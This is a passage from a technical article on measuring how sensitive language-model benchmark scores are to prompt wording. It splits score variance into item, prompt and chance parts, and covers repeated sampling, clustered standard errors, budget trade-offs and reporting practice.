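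Lunardi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a side experiment on their paraphrased multiple-choice questions. They had models answer each question several times with a chain of thought and took the majority answer. This usually raised accuracy by less than 3% but lowered consistency across wordings by about 7%. This is the clearest apparent trade-off among methods that leave the model unchanged. The arithmetic link between the two measures can't easily explain it, because higher accuracy would normally bring higher consistency.

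However, sampling noise might explain it. Lunardi and colleagues' main experiment used the most probable token, which hardly varies between repeats, but majority voting needs randomly sampled responses, so a close vote can go either way. Suppose a model's responses to a two-option question each have a 60% chance of being right, regardless of the wording. With five votes, the majority is right 68% of the time, and the chance of getting the same result for all six wordings is only 10%. A model that always gave its most probable answer would be perfectly consistent on this question.

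After subtracting sampling noise, Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 less sensitive to meaningless added text. Their test differs from Lunardi and colleagues' in too many ways to settle the matter. Repeating the vote on the same wording would show how much of the lost consistency is due to chance.

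## Evaluation designs that separate accuracy from robustness

An evaluator needs to run each prompt variant more than once to tell how much of an apparent prompt effect is due to chance. The most direct design gives the model every item in every variant several times and scores all the responses the same way. The evaluator can then use the same responses to estimate the model's accuracy, the effect of the prompt and the random variation between repeats.

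### Building the design

The evaluator must first decide which prompts the result should cover. A company could sample from its users' real prompts. A benchmark builder could list acceptable wordings, labels and separators and draw combinations at random. A few variants picked because they look difficult can reveal failures, but they are weak evidence of how the model performs on the average prompt.

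Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to share the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. In his test of MMLU, one of five prompts didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the responses. He left this prompt out. Accuracy under the other four ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept the fifth prompt and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, that figure would have been 70%. (These are shares of the uncertainty in an average, so they aren't comparable with the prompt share of variance, which concerns single right-or-wrong marks.)

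Messing's rule excludes reworded items. An evaluator who wants to include them must first check that each new version is still the same problem.

*Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) has the right structure, testing five models on three benchmarks with three prompt styles and five repeats. This produced 10,125 responses, which works out to 45 items per benchmark. But the prompt styles were plain, chain-of-thought and adversarial. Differences between them reflect the effects of reasoning and deliberate pressure, so they can't measure robustness to wording.

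Every item should appear in every variant. If half the items get one wording and half get another, a difference in scores may come from the items rather than the wording.

Evaluations should use the same temperature that people will use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because the variance may only move elsewhere. In his example, a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and random sampling adds 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong, so the sampling variance disappears but the variance between items rises to 1/4, the same total as before. Temperature zero can also increase the variance between variants of an item, because it can turn a tiny difference in probability into a right answer on one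 variant and a wrong answer on another.

When the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can read the probability of the correct option directly instead of repeating the question. Miller recommends this method where possible. It can't be used with a chain of thought, and it works badly if the model would naturally begin its answer with a word other than the option letter.

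Finally, the evaluator should check the scorer by hand on some responses to each variant, since a scorer that makes more mistakes on one variant creates a false prompt effect. If the scorer is a language model, one judge may not be enough. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Several judges can score the same responses, so adding judges doesn't require running the tested model again.

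### Splitting the variance into three parts

The two-part split described earlier divides the variance of a single mark, $A(1-A)$, between items and prompts. Repeated runs of each prompt on the same item can separate the variance due to chance from the prompt part.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that the model gets item $i$ right in variant $j$. Two repeats of that prompt are both right with probability $p_{ij}^2$. Responses to two different variants, $j$ and $k$, are both right with probability $p_{ij}p_{ik}$. Averaging over items and variants gives two rates:

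$$B_{\text{same}}=\mathbb{E}[p_{ij}^2],\qquad B_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}[p_{ij}p_{ik}]\quad (j\neq k).$$

Write $p_i$ for the model's average success rate on item $i$ over the whole population of variants. If the variants are independent draws from that population, $B_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$. The three parts are then:

- The item part is the variance of $p_i$ across items, $B_{\text{diff}}-A^2$.
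- The prompt part is the average variance of $p_{ij}$ around $p_i$, or $B_{\text{same}}-B_{\text{diff}}$.
- The chance part is the average of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, or $A-B_{\text{same}}$.

They add up to the total:

$$A(1-A)=(B_{\text{diff}}-A^2)+(B_{\text{same}}-B_{\text{diff}})+(A-B_{\text{same}}).$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80, two responses to the same prompt are both right 72% of the time, and responses to two different prompt variants of the same item are both right 70% of the time. The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from items, 0.02 (12.5% of the total) from prompts and 0.08 from chance.

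An evaluator who collects one response per prompt knows only $A$ and $B_{\text{diff}}$. The evaluator then attributes everything outside the item part to the prompt. That is 0.10 of the 0.16, or 62.5%, which is five times the prompt's true share.

The overestimate can be large even when wording has no effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that a beta distribution with parameters $A$ and $1-A$ describes well how success rates vary between questions. Under this distribution, chance makes up half of $A(1-A)$, so a single-run design would give a prompt share of 50% for a model that ignores wording. Romanou and colleagues measured about that share for most of their open models. Noise may not account for all of their figures, because the amount of noise depends on how much randomness their settings allowed. For example, they ran Claude at temperature zero, where repeats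 vary much less.

As with small numbers of variants, the evaluator has to compare only pairs of separate responses, never a response with itself. If three of four responses are right, both are right in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of $p_{ij}^2$ is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56%, and adding more items doesn't remove this kind of bias. In Wang's test with five responses per question, leaving out a similar correction made one variance estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

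The estimated prompt part can be slightly negative when the true effect is small. Reporting the negative value is better than replacing it with zero, because raising only the negative estimates would bias an average over many datasets upward.

The prompt part has two sources. Some variants may be harder on every item, and others may help on some items and hurt on others. To separate these sources, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* divides the gap between the best and worst template averages by the average gap within single items, and subtracts the result from one. The resulting "interaction fraction" averaged 54%. Without repeated runs of each prompt, chance inflates this fraction. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly under ten equivalent templates, almost every item will have at least one right and one wrong response, but the template averages will hardly differ,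 so the fraction will be close to 100% even though the templates have no effect.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

The prompt share puts models of different accuracy on one scale, but its denominator includes chance. Two models with the same accuracy and the same prompt variance therefore have the same share, even if one is far more random than the other. Excluding chance gives the prompt's share of the reproducible variance, which does change with the amount of randomness. In the example, this share is 0.02 out of 0.08, or 25%. Both shares also depend on how widely the items vary in difficulty, so evaluators should compare models on the same items.

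Evaluators can also measure prompt effects in log-odds, the logit scale mentioned earlier. This assumes that a rewording of a given strength moves the log-odds equally far at any level of accuracy. For example, a shift of 0.5 raises a success rate of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. Log-odds can't be calculated separately for each prompt, because four right answers out of four would give infinity. Evaluators usually fit a statistical model that estimates all the item and prompt effects together.

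The choice of scale and the temperature can both change the result. When Messing reanalysed his MMLU data in log-odds, the prompt terms rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. For a two-option question answered in one token, halving the temperature doubles every prompt effect in log-odds, even though the model's underlying preferences stay the same.

A matched comparison uses only items on which two models do equally well in the original wording, and compares how much each model's accuracy falls when the items are reworded. It assumes that the models' true success rates match, but the evaluator can match only the observed rates. Suppose two models are 90% and 50% accurate and their success rates follow Wang's distribution. The evaluator keeps the items that both answered correctly once. On these items, the true success rates average 95% for the stronger model and 75% for the weaker one. If the evaluator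 counts the baseline as 100%, the models seem to lose 5 and 25 points on a rewording that has no effect.

Measuring the baseline again with new responses removes the false losses, but the models' true accuracy on the matched items still differs. On items that both models got right in three of four repeats, their true rates would average 78% and 70%. More repeats narrow this gap. The matched items are also unusual, since they tend to be relatively hard for the strong model and relatively easy for the weak one.

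The instability measure in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, called conditional local variance, restricts the comparison in a different way, to "solvable" items that the model gets right under at least one template. With $\mathcal{S}$ as the set of solvable items in a dataset, $s_{ij}$ as the score on item $i$ under template $j$ and $\bar{s}_i$ as the item's average score, this is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)^2 .$$

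The final score is the average over datasets. A model gets full credit for items it always gets right, so the measure still favours accurate models.

The measure also assumes that one success shows the model can solve the item, which is doubtful if it might have guessed. With ten templates and one response to each, a model guessing among four options will get an item right at least once 94% of the time. Selecting items this way inflates the variance too. If the chance of success is 5% under every template, the true variance of a single mark is 0.0475. About 40% of such items will count as solvable, and on those the measured variance will average 0.107, all of it due to chance. With more templates, more of these items count as solvable, so studies with different numbers of templates aren't comparable.

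An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by using some of the responses to select items and the rest to measure robustness. A simpler and better default is to calculate the three parts over all the shared items, without selecting any, and use log-odds as a check. If the two scales rank two models differently, the evaluator can't tell from the data which is more robust.

### What more items, variants or repeats buy

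A test of 500 items in ten variants with four repeats takes 20,000 responses per model. Messing gives a formula for how the error of the average score depends on these numbers. For one model at one temperature, with $N$ items, $K$ variants and $R$ repeats, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{variant}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chance}}}{NKR}.$$

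The two middle terms are the two sources of the prompt part. Suppose that variant averages in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then 0.0004 of the prompt part comes from variants that are harder overall and 0.0196 from interaction with items. The square root of the formula gives these standard errors:

| Items | Variants | Repeats | Responses | Standard error of accuracy |
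|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2.68 points |
| 500 | 10 | 4 | 20,000 | 1.30 points |
| 500 | 10 | 8 | 40,000 | 1.29 points |
| 500 | 20 | 4 | 40,000 | 1.20 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 40,000 | 1.02 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20,000 | 1.03 points |

Doubling the number of items improves the accuracy estimate most, while doubling the repeats barely helps. So for the same 20,000 responses, 1,000 items with two repeats each would be better than 500 with four.

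Messing's simulations with 200 MMLU items support the same conclusion. He estimated the variances from a 30-item pilot, then used the budget first for the remaining items and next for more prompt variants. With the same budget, asking each question three times in a single wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Asking each question once in a single wording worked well until the items ran out. The error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets it was about twice that of the design that added prompt variants.

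Repeats matter more for measuring robustness than for measuring accuracy. With four repeats, chance adds an average variance of 0.08/4, or 0.02, to each prompt's measured success rate, as much as the differences between prompts add. With two repeats, it adds 0.04. Two are enough to estimate and subtract the noise, but the result for each item is less precise, so the evaluator needs more items. Extra repeats also bring diminishing returns. In Miller's example with evenly spread success rates, using two responses instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

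Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. He assumes that the models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that random variation between a model's responses to the same question is negligible. With a realistic amount of that variation and 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, sampling ten responses per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

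### Calculating the uncertainty

Each item accounts for 40 of the 20,000 responses in the example, so the responses are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.28 points. Grouping them by item raises it to 1.13, and also allowing for the choice of variants gives the 1.30 in the table.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between responses in the same group. When he applied them to Anthropic models on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that contains each problem in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Kamal and colleagues used a related method, a generalized estimating equation, to allow for repeated use of each item. They found that the effect of each kind of prompt change depended on both the model and the dataset, and they recommend reporting each combination separately.

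Grouping by item isn't enough if the conclusion is meant to apply to other prompts, because all the items share the same few variants. In the example, the error from choosing a single prompt stays at 2 points however many items the evaluator adds. Messing showed this problem using language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of responses. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all his judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

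Some leaderboards don't even account for the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks and bases its intervals only on reruns of those tasks. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A new harness changes much more than wording, so this analysis doesn't measure robustness to rewording. Intervals based only on reruns are fine if the evaluator cares only about those exact tasks in that setup.

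An evaluator can bootstrap the prompt share by drawing items at random, keeping all the responses to each item together, and recalculating the three parts each time. Drawing individual repeats with replacement would bias $B_{\text{same}}$ upward, because two copies of one response always agree. Drawing variants with replacement would bias $B_{\text{diff}}$ upward in the same way. Recalculating the result with each variant left out in turn is a safer way to see how much it depends on the choice of variants. Even with ten variants, the estimate of how much their averages vary has a margin of error of nearly half its value, if those averages are roughly normally distributed.

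Evaluators should compare two models item by item when both answered the same items, because the same items tend to be hard for both. In Wang's example, HumanEval, which has 164 problems, an unpaired comparison at 50% accuracy with one response per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing and averaging over many responses lower this to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models. The same approach works for robustness if the evaluator calculates the difference in prompt share in each bootstrap sample, using the same items for both models.

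### Choosing from thousands of variants

Small differences in format multiply quickly. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues combined six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six option orders, 13 phrasings, and prompts with and without solved examples, which makes 6,552 variants per item. They took 7,800 items from multiple-choice benchmarks and published 250 million responses from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Generating the responses took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which they estimate would cost over $25,000 on a cloud service.

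Few evaluators have the resources for a test this large, but they can use the published responses to plan a smaller one. For example, they can repeatedly sample ten variants and measure how far the average score on those ten typically is from the average over all variants. This difference may not be the same for larger models or for models that reason at length.

Habba and colleagues ran simulations of this kind to find how to choose a good prompt with the fewest responses. Choosing the best value for each feature separately, such as the best separator and the best phrasing, worked better than choosing the prompt with the highest observed score. The highest-scoring prompt became a reliable choice only after tens of millions of responses. This makes sense because every response provides evidence about each feature of its prompt, while a single prompt gets few responses and may score highest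 by luck. A test can therefore vary all the features at once and still estimate the average effect of each one from a small sample.

DOVE's most extreme result, in which OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt, shows why the choice of prompt variants matters. One of the option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that strongly prefers one position could produce much of this range without being sensitive to wording. To measure sensitivity to wording, an evaluator should shuffle the options independently of which one is correct.

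PromptEval (Polo et al., 2024) reduces the number of responses by testing only some combinations of items and templates and fitting a statistical model to predict the rest. On MMLU, this method estimated how accuracy varied over 100 templates with only as many responses as it takes to run two templates in full. The statistical model gives each item and each template its own effect but has no separate term for how they interact. The method suits an evaluator who wants the average accuracy for a typical template or the worst one. To estimate the prompt share, the evaluator still needs several variants and repeats of the same items.

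### What to report

With the following information, readers can check a robustness claim and compare it with others:

- the population of variants, how the evaluator sampled it, and any variants left out, with reasons
- the numbers of items, variants and repeats
- the model version, provider, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit
- the scorer and its error rate for each variant, along with the shares of refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable answers
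- accuracy on the original wording and averaged over variants
- the item, prompt and chance parts for each dataset and kind of change, including negative estimates
- standard errors, and whether they allow for the choice of items, variants or both
- for two models, the difference on shared items and its standard error
- the score of every response, so that others can recalculate the results
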